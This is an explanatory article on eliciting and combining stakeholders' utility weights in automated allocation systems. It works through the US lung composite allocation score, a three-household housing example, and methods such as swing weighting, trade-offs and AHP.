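# Eliciting and Combining Stakeholders' Utility Weights in Automated Decision Systems

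## What utility weights are and which systems use them

Utility weights are numbers that set how much each consideration, or each person, counts in a decision where no option is best in every way. Someone choosing between a job with higher pay and one with more holiday can make the trade-off mentally. An organisation that ranks patients for a donor organ, or households for a flat, usually has to write it down, because software applies the same rule to every case and the people it turns down may ask why. The most common written form is a *weighted sum*, in which the organisation multiplies each option's score on each consideration by a weight, adds the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Such rules are part of multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, and their theory comes from decision theory and economics.

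Someone has to judge what the weights should be, because data about patients or households do not supply them. A housing office can look up how long a family has waited, and a hospital can estimate how likely a patient is to die within the year, but no record contains how many months of waiting should offset a given risk. Many designers therefore ask the people concerned for weights or infer weights from their choices, which is called *elicitation*. People disagree, and combining their sets of weights, utilities or rankings into one is called *aggregation*.

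### The basic terms

A *stakeholder* is a person or group affected by a system's decisions or entitled to a say in them. An *attribute* is something the system compares options on, such as urgency or waiting time. A *score* is an option's position on one attribute, on a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum, often 0 and 1. A *utility* is a single number for how good one stakeholder considers an option across all attributes.

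An *attribute weight* compares full-scale moves. If urgency has a weight of 0.6 and waiting time a weight of 0.3, then going from the bottom to the top of the urgency scale is worth twice as much as going from the bottom to the top of the waiting scale. "Urgency matters twice as much as waiting" has no definite meaning until someone fixes what the least and the most urgent cases are. With weights w and scores s, a stakeholder's utility for an option x under a weighted sum is

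U(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + … + wₙsₙ(x)

and the weights by convention add up to 1 or to 100.

While the weights above measure how much an objective counts, a *group weight* measures how much one stakeholder or group counts relative to the others when someone combines their utilities or weights. The two are easy to confuse because a finished system often comes with only one set of numbers. Suppose a housing office publishes a weight of 0.4 for waiting time. Everyone it asked may have answered 0.4. Or the tenants may have wanted 0.5 and the staff 0.1, and the office may have given the tenants three times as much weight as the staff, since 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. Anyone who wants to dispute the figure needs to know which happened, because in the first case the disagreement is about waiting time, while in the second it may be about how much the staff's answers should count.

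### A score for donor lungs

In the United States, a weighted sum determines who gets the first offer of a donor's lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national allocation rules, overseen by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The weighted sum, called the *composite allocation score*, took effect on 9 March 2023, according to HRSA. Until then, the rules sorted candidates into classes by blood type and distance from the donor hospital, and ranked them by a medical score only within each class. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) describes how a candidate 248 nautical miles away came ahead of one 252 miles away with a higher medical score, because a class boundary lay between them. A hard boundary works like a weight so large that no other advantage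 can make up for it. The composite score gives distance an ordinary weight, as one of eight attributes.

According to HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, each candidate gets a rating between 0 and 100% on each of eight attributes. The system multiplies each rating by the attribute's weight, adds the products and ranks the candidates from highest total to lowest. The table gives the original weights and those in force since 7 May 2026. Its last two columns follow one of the guide's worked examples, a 69-year-old candidate with blood type B who once donated an organ and whose hospital is 260 nautical miles from the lung donor's.

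| Attribute | Weight, 2023 | Weight, since May 2026 | Example: rating | Example: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 | 13.69% | 3.23 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 | 69.55% | 16.42 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | 44.76% | 2.11 |
| Sensitisation (antibodies that rule out donors) | 5 | 4.72 | 9.51% | 0.45 |
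| Height | 5 | 4.72 | 18.23% | 0.86 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 | 0% | 0 |
| Prior living donor | 5 | 4.72 | 100% | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 10 | 15 | 85.93% | 12.89 |
| Total, before rounding | 100 | 100 | | 40.69 |

Nearly a third of this candidate's points come from distance. Every candidate within 400 nautical miles gets at least 12.75 of the 15 points for distance, and these shared points don't affect how those candidates rank against each other. Distance can therefore separate them by at most 2.25 points.

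The ratings need as much attention as the weights. Alcorn (2020), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Organs Project*, a consultation paper for the network's lung committee, split the design into two decisions: how much weight each attribute should carry, and how to rate candidates within it. Researchers would build the rating scales from evidence, while the balance between broad goals such as urgency and efficiency was a question of values. The finished score does not keep the two so far apart. Take the urgency rating, which is

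(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days, out of the next 365, that the candidate can expect to live without a transplant. For the example candidate d is 200. A straight-line scale would give a rating of about 45% and 10.7 points; the curve gives 13.69% and 3.2 points. The designers bent the scale, as HRSA explains, to magnify the differences among the most urgent patients. That is a decision about who should come first, and it sits in the rating formula, where a reader of the weights alone would miss it.

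The revision of May 2026 changed the weights and replaced the distance scale. The weight on placement efficiency rose from 10 to 15, and the network multiplied every other weight by 85/90 to make room, so the other seven attributes kept their proportions to one another. Under the old and new formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), a candidate 1,000 nautical miles away used to score about 1.25 points below an otherwise identical candidate 400 nautical miles away, and now scores 9 points below. The penalty for the extra distance rose about sevenfold, although the weight rose only by half.

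The network wanted to cut travel and have fewer hospitals near the top of each list, after HRSA found that more organs were going to people out of turn. Its Board passed the change as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, and the measure expires twelve months after taking effect unless the Board makes it permanent. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that wants the old weights back, writes that the network's medical experts unanimously opposed the change. The minutes from OPTN (2025) record slightly milder opposition. The lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system then, but it also voted, with nine in favour and three abstaining, that 15 points and the new scale were the most responsible course if the Board felt it had to act. In the committee's modelling, deaths on the waiting list rose once the weight went above 15.

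One attribute in the table, being under 18 when listed, again raises the question of how much a person counts. It is formally an attribute like any other, rated either 0 or 100%, but in effect its weight is a fixed bonus for belonging to a group. The bonus is worth exactly 80% of the urgency scale, which is what an adult would gain if expected survival over the coming year dropped from 365 days to about 24. In another of HRSA's examples, a 16-year-old who can expect to live 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant totals 67.64 points, some 27 more than the 69-year-old with 200 days. Age at listing accounts for 18.89 of the 16-year-old's points. The two candidates would hardly appear on the same list, since one is 91 cm tall and the other 195 cm, and no donor's lungs would suit both. One can defend the bonus, as the network does on grounds of access for children, but it is a judgement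 about whose claim is stronger, expressed as an attribute weight. The weights also depend on whose opinions went into them. UNOS's *New policy to allocate donor lungs takes effect* reports that nearly 200 people, including patients, took part in an exercise on priorities.

Lungs were the first organ to get such a score in the United States. The plan in 2020 was to do the same for the other organs, but in November 2025 the Board was still discussing when to restart that work.

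### Three households and one flat

The lung score has eight attributes and several curved scales, so an invented case with three attributes is easier to work through by hand. A system has to give a vacant flat to household A, B or C. It scores each household from 0 to 1 on urgency of need, time spent waiting, and fit with the flat (for instance, whether the number of rooms suits the household).

| Household | Urgency | Waiting time | Fit with the flat |
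|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A has the most urgent need but applied most recently. B has waited longest but has the least urgent need. C is in the middle on need and waiting time and suits the flat best. No household scores at least as well as another on all three attributes, so the scores alone do not settle who should get the flat.

Three groups of stakeholders have views on the weights. The caseworkers, who see families in bad situations every day, put 0.7 on urgency, 0.2 on waiting time and 0.1 on fit. The applicants on the waiting list put 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The landlord cares mostly about fit: 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. For the caseworkers, household A comes to

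0.7 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.76

and the same sum for each group and household gives nine utilities.

| Stakeholder | Weights (urgency, waiting, fit) | A | B | C | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **0.76** | 0.37 | 0.50 | A |
| Applicants | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.44 | **0.69** | 0.50 | B |
| Landlord | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.42 | **0.50** | C |

The groups prefer different households even though they accept the same scores. A leads by 0.8 on urgency, and B leads by 0.8 on waiting time. Under the caseworkers' weights, A's lead is worth 0.56 and B's is worth 0.16, so they prefer A. Under the applicants' weights, A's lead is worth 0.24 and B's is worth 0.48, so they prefer B. (B's small advantage on fit adds 0.01 to its total in both cases.) Better information about the households would end this disagreement only if it changed the scores.

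Household C gets a total of 0.50 from every stakeholder because it scores 0.50 on every attribute, and any weights that add up to 1 then give 0.50. The identical totals are therefore not evidence that the stakeholders agree. C ranks first for the landlord because the landlord's weights bring A and B below 0.50.

The table contains three sets of attribute weights but no group weights, which would determine how much the caseworkers' views count relative to the landlord's. The system cannot assign the flat until someone sets those group weights or picks a rule for combining the groups' views that sets them implicitly.

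The nine numbers can be read as ordinal or cardinal. On an *ordinal* reading, only their order matters. The caseworkers rank A above C and C above B, and the figures 3, 2 and 1 would record that just as well as 0.76, 0.50 and 0.37. So would the squares of the utilities, or any other transformation that keeps the order. On a *cardinal* reading, the gaps matter too. The caseworkers' gap between A and C is 0.26 and their gap between C and B is 0.13, so moving from C to A is worth twice as much to them as moving from B to C. Squaring the numbers would raise that ratio to nearly three, so a cardinal scale does not allow it.

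John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries to give the gaps between utilities a testable meaning. If the caseworkers' utilities are cardinal in this sense, the caseworkers should be indifferent between giving the flat to C for certain and holding a draw in which A has a one-in-three chance and B a two-in-three chance, because ⅓ × 0.76 + ⅔ × 0.37 = 0.50. Real caseworkers might well refuse that draw, since people can hold firm views on how to trade urgency against waiting time and still dislike gambling with either. Weights that describe their choices between certain outcomes therefore may not describe their choices between risky ones.

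A cardinal scale also has no natural zero or unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding a constant to all of the caseworkers' utilities, or doubling them, leaves every ratio between gaps unchanged. The caseworkers' 0.76 for A therefore does not show that they are more satisfied with A than the applicants are with B, which has a utility of 0.69 for them. That claim would be an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another, and having both groups' weights add up to 1 does not justify such a judgement.

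## How weights are turned into decisions

The totals for households A, B and C took the scores as known. Most systems have to act before anyone knows how things will turn out, so a prediction comes before the weighted sum. For each possible action, the system lists the outcomes that could follow and estimates how likely each one is. It measures every outcome on every attribute, in natural units such as days or miles, and a *value function* converts each measurement into a score between 0 and 1. The weighted sum of those scores gives each outcome a total. Finally the system averages the totals, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability, and picks the action with the highest average:

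EU(a) = Σⱼ pⱼ(a) × [w₁v₁(x₁ⱼ) + w₂v₂(x₂ⱼ) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙⱼ)]

Here pⱼ(a) is the probability of outcome j after action a, xᵢⱼ is the level of attribute i in that outcome, and vᵢ is that attribute's value function. The average is the action's *expected utility*.

Suppose household A has only a 30% chance of accepting the flat, and a standing rule passes a refused flat to B. For the caseworkers, an offer to A is then worth 0.3 × 0.76 + 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.487, while an offer to C, who is certain to accept, is worth 0.50. They should make the offer to C, although they would still most like A to have the flat. The forecast changed the decision without any change in the weights. Even so, Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, thought preferences were the weakest part of such an analysis, because modellers already had ways of estimating probabilities but far less practice in measuring what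 people want.

Designers sometimes leave out the value functions, and the weights then lose their meaning. In *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, Wohlrab and Garlan (2021) give the example of a robot planning a mission with weights of 0.8 for safety, 0.1 for speed and 0.1 for energy. Their example formula multiplies these by the expected number of collisions, the number of time steps and the watt-hours used. On a mission of 200 steps with 0.1 expected collisions, speed would contribute 20 to the total and safety 0.08. Lower values are also better on all three measures, so the highest total would be the worst mission. Wohlrab and Garlan note that preferences often follow an S-shaped curve between a level that is insufficient and one that is good enough, but they leave finding those levels to later work.

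When the value function is curved, the result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after the curve. The lung score applies its urgency curve to an average, the candidate's expected days of survival over the coming year. A candidate with even odds of dying at once or surviving the year has an average of 182.5 days, which the curve converts to a rating of 16.7%, or 3.9 points at the current weight. The expected-utility formula would rate the two outcomes separately and then average the ratings, which gives 50%, or 11.8 points. The lung score is a priority scale, and its designers did not have to follow expected utility theory, but anyone who reads its weights as utility weights will misjudge how it treats risk.

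### When a weighted sum fits a person's preferences

People can state weights when asked, but whether any set of weights would reproduce their choices depends on how the attributes interact. The main condition is *preferential independence*, which means that the trade-off a person makes between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. If this holds for every pair among three or more attributes, and some technical conditions are met, a weighted sum of value functions can reproduce the person's ranking of outcomes that involve no uncertainty. In *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, Abbas (2010) uses a peanut butter and jelly sandwich to show how the condition can fail, since how much peanut butter people want depends on how much jelly there is.

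Substitutes cause the same problem in housing. A family looking for a flat wants its children to be able to either walk to school or take a school bus. It might pay £80 a month in extra rent to be on the bus route if the school is far away, but only £10 if the school is round the corner. A weighted sum gives the bus the same weight in both cases, so it misstates the value of the bus for at least one of the flats.

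The requirement is stricter under risk. When a system averages weighted sums, the result depends only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on which levels occur together. This is acceptable only if the attributes satisfy *additive independence*. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) contains the standard treatment. The family can test whether additive independence holds for them by comparing two coin tosses. The first decides between a flat with both the school and the bus and a flat with neither, and the second between a flat with only the school and a flat with only the bus. Both give a 50% chance of the school and a 50% chance of the bus, so every weighted sum rates them equally. The family would choose the second because the children can get to school whichever way the coin lands, which means additive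 independence fails.

The usual alternative is the *multiplicative* form:

1 + k·u(x) = [1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)] × … × [1 + k·kₙuₙ(xₙ)]

Each kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best level and everything else at its worst. Nobody has to state k, because it follows from giving the outcome that is best on everything a utility of 1. Suppose the family rates a flat with only the school at 0.9 and a flat with only the bus also at 0.9. Then k is about −0.99 and the formula reduces to

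u = 0.9 × school + 0.9 × bus − 0.8 × school × bus

A flat with both has a utility of 1.0, and the two coin tosses have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.9, consistent with the family's choice. For complements, the product term is positive. A wheelchair user, for example, may value step-free entry and an accessible bathroom at only 0.2 each without the other, which makes the product term +0.6.

Keeney shows that the sum of the kᵢ determines which case applies. If they add up to 1, the weighted sum is right. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative, as with the school and the bus, and if they add up to less, k is positive. An office that follows the convention of rescaling weights to add up to 1 loses the evidence about whether a weighted sum was suitable. For example, it would turn the family's 0.9 and 0.9 into 0.5 and 0.5.

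One can check with the person concerned whether either form applies. With three or more attributes, one of the two forms applies if some attribute forms a preferentially independent pair with each of the others, and the person's preferences among gambles on that attribute do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Keeney proved this in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* and noted that people can be expected to manage these checks, since each involves a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one.

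More flexible formulas need many more answers. In one application that Keeney surveys, Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots how safe a landing would be with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel. Their formula let all three attributes interact and needed eight constants per pilot, one for each combination of best and worst levels. They tested each pilot's formula on forty pairs of situations and judged the results satisfactory. The same approach would need 256 constants for the eight attributes of the lung score.

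There is also a theoretical argument for simple formulas. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove that if utilities can take any shape in which more is never worse, finding the best outcome for just two people can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They take this as a reason to use weighted sums. But this is a worst-case result about arbitrary utilities, and many less general forms are still more flexible than a weighted sum. The multiplicative form, for instance, needs no more questions than the additive one.

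### Trade-offs that a weighted sum forces or rules out

A weighted sum lets gains on one attribute make up for losses on another. If the scales have no maximum, enough saved watt-hours will outweigh any number of collisions. Scales from 0 to 1 limit this trade-off. With the robot's weights on such scales, a mission that is best on speed and energy instead of worst on both gains 0.2, which offsets a loss of up to a quarter of the safety scale. Some people will find that acceptable, and others will think that no gain in speed or energy should make up for a loss of safety. Wohlrab and Garlan concede that criteria mandated by law, such as safety constraints, cannot be traded off in this way and that their method still has to accommodate them.

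Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable compromises, whatever the weights. Take three options that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two attributes. No option beats another on both attributes, so each is a reasonable choice. With a weight of w on the first attribute and 1 − w on the second, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third option never has the highest total. If the office ignored fit with the flat, household C could never be chosen either, because A or B would always total at least 0.6 against C's 0.5. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) mentions this as a known weakness that depends on the shape of the set of efficient options.

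A person who wants to avoid a zero on any attribute can coherently prefer the third option. A coin toss between the other two averages 0.5 on each attribute, compared with 0.4 for the third option, so someone whose preferences are additively independent should prefer the toss. But the toss always leaves one attribute at zero. If a person who wants to avoid that has to state weights anyway, the system will pick one of the extremes and report that choice as the one they prefer.

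Designers can reach the compromise by changing the rule. The table compares four rules on the same options. The last column uses the multiplicative form with the wheelchair user's constants, both 0.2.

| Option | Weighted sum, equal weights | Equal weights on square roots of scores | Lower of the two scores | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1) | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
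| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.40 | **0.63** | **0.40** | **0.26** |

The square-root column is still a weighted sum, but its value function makes the first steps up each scale worth more than later ones. The choice of scale therefore partly determines whether a weighted sum can select a compromise. The same choice between a sum and a rule that protects the lowest score arises when a system combines different people's utilities.

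A *minimum threshold* is simpler to explain. The designer rejects every option that scores below, say, 0.3 on either attribute, and applies the weights to the rest. People seem to reason like this often. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the US public about who should get a donor kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other non-linear treatments of a patient's features. Some had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, so they counted waiting time only once it reached that range.

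The drawback of a threshold is that a tiny shortfall on one criterion can outweigh a large advantage on another. With the floor at 0.3, an option at (0.95, 0.29) loses to one at (0.3, 0.3). A threshold also gives people who can influence the scores a reason to push a case over the line. The US rules for donor hearts sort candidates into six tiers of urgency, based partly on the devices keeping them alive. After a 2018 revision put patients on a certain balloon pump in the second tier, the share of patients on one rose from 7.0% to 24.9%, according to Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. Medical need alone is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though some of those patients surely needed the pump.

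Under *strict priority*, a lower-ranked objective counts only when options tie on the higher one. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman et al., 2020) applies this rule to kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Its algorithm maximizes the number of transplants and uses people's weights only to choose among plans that achieve that maximum. The weights can therefore affect who gets a kidney without reducing the number of transplants. Ties are common because transplants are counted in whole numbers. If the top objective were a finely graded score like the one for lungs, ties would be rare and the second objective would hardly ever matter.

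### Weights on cases and weights on results

The attributes in the lung score describe a candidate. Attributes can also describe what an entire policy achieves over a year, such as how many people die waiting or how many years of life the transplants add. The designer then weights those results and looks for the policy π with the highest total

W(π) = w₁Y₁(π) + w₂Y₂(π) + … + wₙYₙ(π)

where each Y is a result of the policy, usually estimated by simulation and put on a common scale. The winning policy may well be another points score for candidates, but with weights that a computer found and no stakeholder ever stated.

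People can be asked which candidate should come first or which features of candidates matter more (*case-level* elicitation), or which overall results are better (*outcome-level* elicitation). The US transplant network has used case-level elicitation. In OPTN (2022), 431 participants compared pairs of attributes, described as patient profiles, by how important each should be for a kidney candidate's priority.

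The case against asking in this way goes back to *FutureMatch* (Dickerson and Sandholm, 2015), which separates the ends of a kidney exchange from the means. Experts choose an end, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible, and the system learns the means from data, a task that in Dickerson and Sandholm's experience people "handle poorly". The means are hard to choose because a match made today uses up a donor who might have been more useful later. For example, a donor with blood type O can give to patients of any blood type, so giving that kidney to someone with other options may leave a patient who is harder to match without one. *FutureMatch* estimates the future usefulness of each kind of patient and donor, called its *potential*, and adjusts the weights of possible matches accordingly. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*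 (2026) applies the idea to hearts.

On data from a real exchange, Dickerson and Sandholm found that their system was more efficient than ordinary matching, even when theirs was set to pursue equity and the ordinary method was set to pursue efficiency. If the result holds up elsewhere, choosing a good method can matter more than choosing between two reasonable goals.

Dickerson and Sandholm applied the distinction to optimising a policy. Anagnostides and colleagues, including Sandholm, apply it to the questions put to stakeholders. They argue that asking people to weight attributes makes them solve an optimisation problem that should be left to a computer, and that asking them to choose between two patients doesn't show them a policy's long-run effects. The lung score supports this view, because it took modelling, not anyone's values, to show that a distance weight above 15 would mean more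 deaths on the waiting list. Zilberstein and colleagues, who tried asking about outcomes in a small survey on heart transplants, add that weights on outcomes stay usable when the patients or the supply of donors change.

Case-level weights are also hard to interpret, because different reasons can produce the same weight. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a tentative survey on heart allocation that gave candidates who had once donated an organ a weight of 13.9%. Respondents may have felt that past donors are owed something, or they may have expected a reward to encourage more people to donate, a prediction that data could test.

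Some people do care who gets the organ and why, even when the totals are the same. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, most of the reasons people gave concerned results, such as the years of life gained or the number of dependants helped, but some did not. Several participants wanted to know about a patient's smoking or drinking to predict whether the new kidney would last, which an outcome-level system could handle. But some held it against patients that they had been warned and carried on, a judgement about the past that no forecast of results contains. Participants also gave different reasons for considering waiting time. Some saw it as a sign of urgency or of years of suffering on dialysis, while others thought it fair that whoever had waited longest should go next. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common such views are, but a list of totals would misrepresent some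 of the people consulted.

Supporters of outcome-level questions can answer part of this objection by adding distribution to the list of results. Zilberstein and colleagues, for example, include transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups among their six objectives. Maximising a single total can be harsh. David G. Robinson told Marketplace that doctors redesigning the US kidney rules at first wanted to maximise total years of life, which would have always put the youngest and healthiest patients first. Past conduct and turn-taking are harder to add. A designer could count how many organs go to people who jumped the queue, but a stakeholder who weights that count is again judging how individual cases should be decided. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists equal treatment alongside maximising benefit among the principles that bioethicists defend, so support for equal treatment is not limited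 to lay people.

Abbas distinguishes attributes people value for themselves from those they value only for their effect on something else, which could help sort the attributes. A house buyer who cares about total cost has no separate reason to care about maintenance costs, so weighting both would count the same money twice, unless the buyer also takes pride in a house that needs little upkeep. The test is whether the breakdown still matters when the total is held fixed. In organ allocation, distance would probably stop mattering to most people once they knew how many patients would die and how many organs would be wasted. Waiting time would still matter to someone who thinks a queue should be respected even if jumping it changes none of the totals.

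## Asking people for weights directly

The housing example took the three groups' weights as given. In practice, an analyst has to turn an applicant's statement that "waiting should count most" into weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and those weights depend a good deal on how the analyst asks the question.

### Ratings, swings and trade-offs

The quickest way to get weights is to ask for ratings. In *direct rating*, the simplest of the common methods surveyed in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation* (Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg, 2012), a person rates each attribute from 0 to 100. Suppose an applicant gives urgency 45, waiting time 90 and fit 15. The analyst divides each rating by the total of 150 to get weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. In *point allocation*, the applicant instead divides 100 points among the attributes, giving them 30, 60 and 10. In a comparison cited in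 the survey, direct ratings were more stable than point allocations when the same people answered twice. Point allocation also requires people to keep track of how many points are left.

In SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique developed by the psychologist Ward Edwards, a person gives the least important attribute 10 points and works upwards from there. The applicant would give fit 10, urgency 30 and waiting 60. Since the scale has no upper limit, the same applicant might give waiting 100 on another day, which would raise its weight from 0.60 to 0.71.

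An analyst can ask all of these questions without mentioning how far an attribute can vary. *Swing weighting* includes this range in the question. The analyst describes a household with the weakest claim to the flat, with no urgent need, no time on the list and the worst fit, and asks which one attribute the applicant would most like to raise to the top of its scale. If the waiting scale runs from 0 to 20 years, the applicant might choose that change, which gets 100 points. The change from least to most urgent gets 50, because the applicant finds it half as valuable, and the change from worst to best fit gets 17. Dividing each score by the total of 167 gives the same weights as before, but each now refers to a definite change.

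In the *trade-off* method nobody rates importance. The analyst describes two households that fit the flat equally badly. One has the most urgent need and applied yesterday, and the other has waited 20 years and has no urgent need. The applicant prefers the second, so the analyst shortens its wait until the applicant cannot choose between them. Say this happens at 10 years. If the value function for waiting is a straight line, 10 years scores 0.5, and

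w(urgency) × 1 = w(waiting) × 0.5

If the applicant also finds a perfect fit worth as much as three years and four months of waiting, fit has a sixth of the weight of waiting, and the three weights again come to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The calculation depends on the value function. If an applicant gives the same answer but feels that the first ten years of waiting deserve 0.7 of the scale, urgency has 0.7 of the weight of waiting. The questions are also harder, and there can be many of them. Two are enough for three attributes, but comparing every pair of the lung score's eight attributes to check that the answers are consistent takes 28.

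People's answers to trade-off questions also depend on how the questions are set up. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) asked 336 people in six European countries about apartments that differed in rent (€600 to €1,500 a month), commute (5 to 15 km) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 m). Each person answered in two ways, once by adjusting the attribute they cared about most to match each of the others, and once by adjusting the others to match the one they cared about least. Consistent answers would give the same weights both ways, but on average the middle attribute got 0.27 the first way and 0.33 the second, while the top attribute got 0.59 and 0.55. Sun and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, arguing that people start adjusting from the worst level and stop too soon, which gives too much weight to whichever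 attribute they are adjusting. They recommend asking both ways and fitting one set of weights to all the answers, which gave the middle attribute 0.30. That may well be an improvement, but the combined weights could still be wrong, and the experiment had no independent record of what the participants wanted to check them against.

Some analysts ask only for a ranking of the attributes instead of precise weights. They usually then average all the sets of weights that are compatible with the ranking. With three attributes, the result is always 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which is close to what the applicants wanted. The caseworkers would get the same weights, with urgency first, although they wanted 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Groups agree on rankings more easily than on numbers, but a ranking doesn't show how much more one attribute matters than the next.

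### Comparing attributes in pairs

The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) in the 1970s. It also uses pairs of attributes, but the analyst asks which attribute in each pair is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose a caseworker answers 3 for urgency over waiting, 5 for urgency over fit and 2 for waiting over fit. The analyst enters these answers above the diagonal of a matrix and their reciprocals below it.

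| | Urgency | Waiting | Fit | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Waiting | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Fit | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of the first row is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5. Dividing each row's geometric mean by the sum of all three, 3.80, gives the weights. Saaty's own procedure uses the principal eigenvector of the matrix, which gives the same weights for three attributes and usually similar weights for more than three.

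The caseworker's answers do not quite agree with each other. If urgency is three times as important as waiting, and waiting is twice as important as fit, urgency should be six times as important as fit, and the caseworker said five. Saaty's *consistency ratio* measures such discrepancies. The analyst multiplies the matrix by the weights. For urgency this gives

1 × 0.6483 + 3 × 0.2297 + 5 × 0.1220 = 1.9474

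which is 3.004 times the weight of urgency. With perfectly consistent answers, the multiple would be exactly 3, the number of attributes, and any inconsistency pushes it higher. The excess divided by n − 1, here 0.004 / 2, is the consistency index. The analyst then divides the index by the average index of matrices filled in at random, about 0.58 for three attributes in Saaty's original tables. The ratio here is about 0.003. Saaty's rule of thumb is to accept anything below 0.10 and otherwise to ask the person to reconsider.

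This test is lenient in some cases and unfair in others. If the caseworker had answered 3 for urgency over fit, urgency would be three times as important as each of the others, which implies that waiting and fit are equally important. That contradicts the caseworker's answer that waiting is twice as important as fit, yet the ratio would be only 0.05. Someone whose true weights are 25, 5 and 1 is consistent but cannot report that the first is 25 times as important as the last, because the scale stops at 9. Their answers of 5, 5 and 9 would give a ratio just above 0.10, and the analyst would send them back. The ratio also cannot detect when someone consistently answers a different question from the one the analyst had in mind.

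Many people answer in words, which software then converts to numbers, and the conversion is open to dispute. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) describes an alternative "balanced" scale on which "slightly more important" means a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3, and "strongly more important" means 2.33 instead of 5. Converting the same three answers from the caseworker on this scale gives urgency a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.65, waiting 0.30 and fit 0.22. Household A still comes first, but its lead over C shrinks from 0.22 to 0.08.

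### Why importance needs a range

Suppose the housing office decides that a waiting scale of 0 to 20 years is too short and extends it to 50. Household A has waited 4 years, B 20 and C 10, so their scores for waiting drop from 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.08, 0.4 and 0.2. The office keeps the applicants' weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Household A now totals

0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.368

and B totals 0.33. B used to lead with 0.69 against 0.44. The applicants' favourite has changed although no applicant changed their mind and no household's circumstances changed.

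The weights had to change with the scale. A move from bottom to top of the waiting scale now covers two and a half times as many years, so its weight should be two and a half times as large before the analyst makes the weights add up to 1 again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, derive the general rule. If the range of an attribute with weight w grows by a factor T, its new weight should be

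w′ = Tw / (Tw + 1 − w)

For the applicants this is 1.5 / 1.9, or 0.79, and the other two weights shrink to 0.16 and 0.05. B leads again, 0.36 to 0.23. On the old scale, the applicants could accurately say that waiting is twice as important as urgency, but on the new one they would have to say "five times" to express the same trade-off, in which the whole urgency scale is worth ten years of waiting.

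When the US organ network was preparing the lung score, it wanted to know what weights the old rules implied so that it could compare them with what people said they wanted. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a points formula to 6,466 ranked lists of candidates for adult donors' lungs from 2018, aiming to reproduce the rankings as closely as possible. The correlation between the actual and reproduced ranks averaged 0.93. The formula gives a candidate 0.040 points for each point of the medical score then in use and subtracts 0.007 for each nautical mile between the donor's hospital and the candidate's. An identical blood type is worth 2.016 points more than a compatible one, and candidates aged 12 or over get 1.601 points more than younger children.

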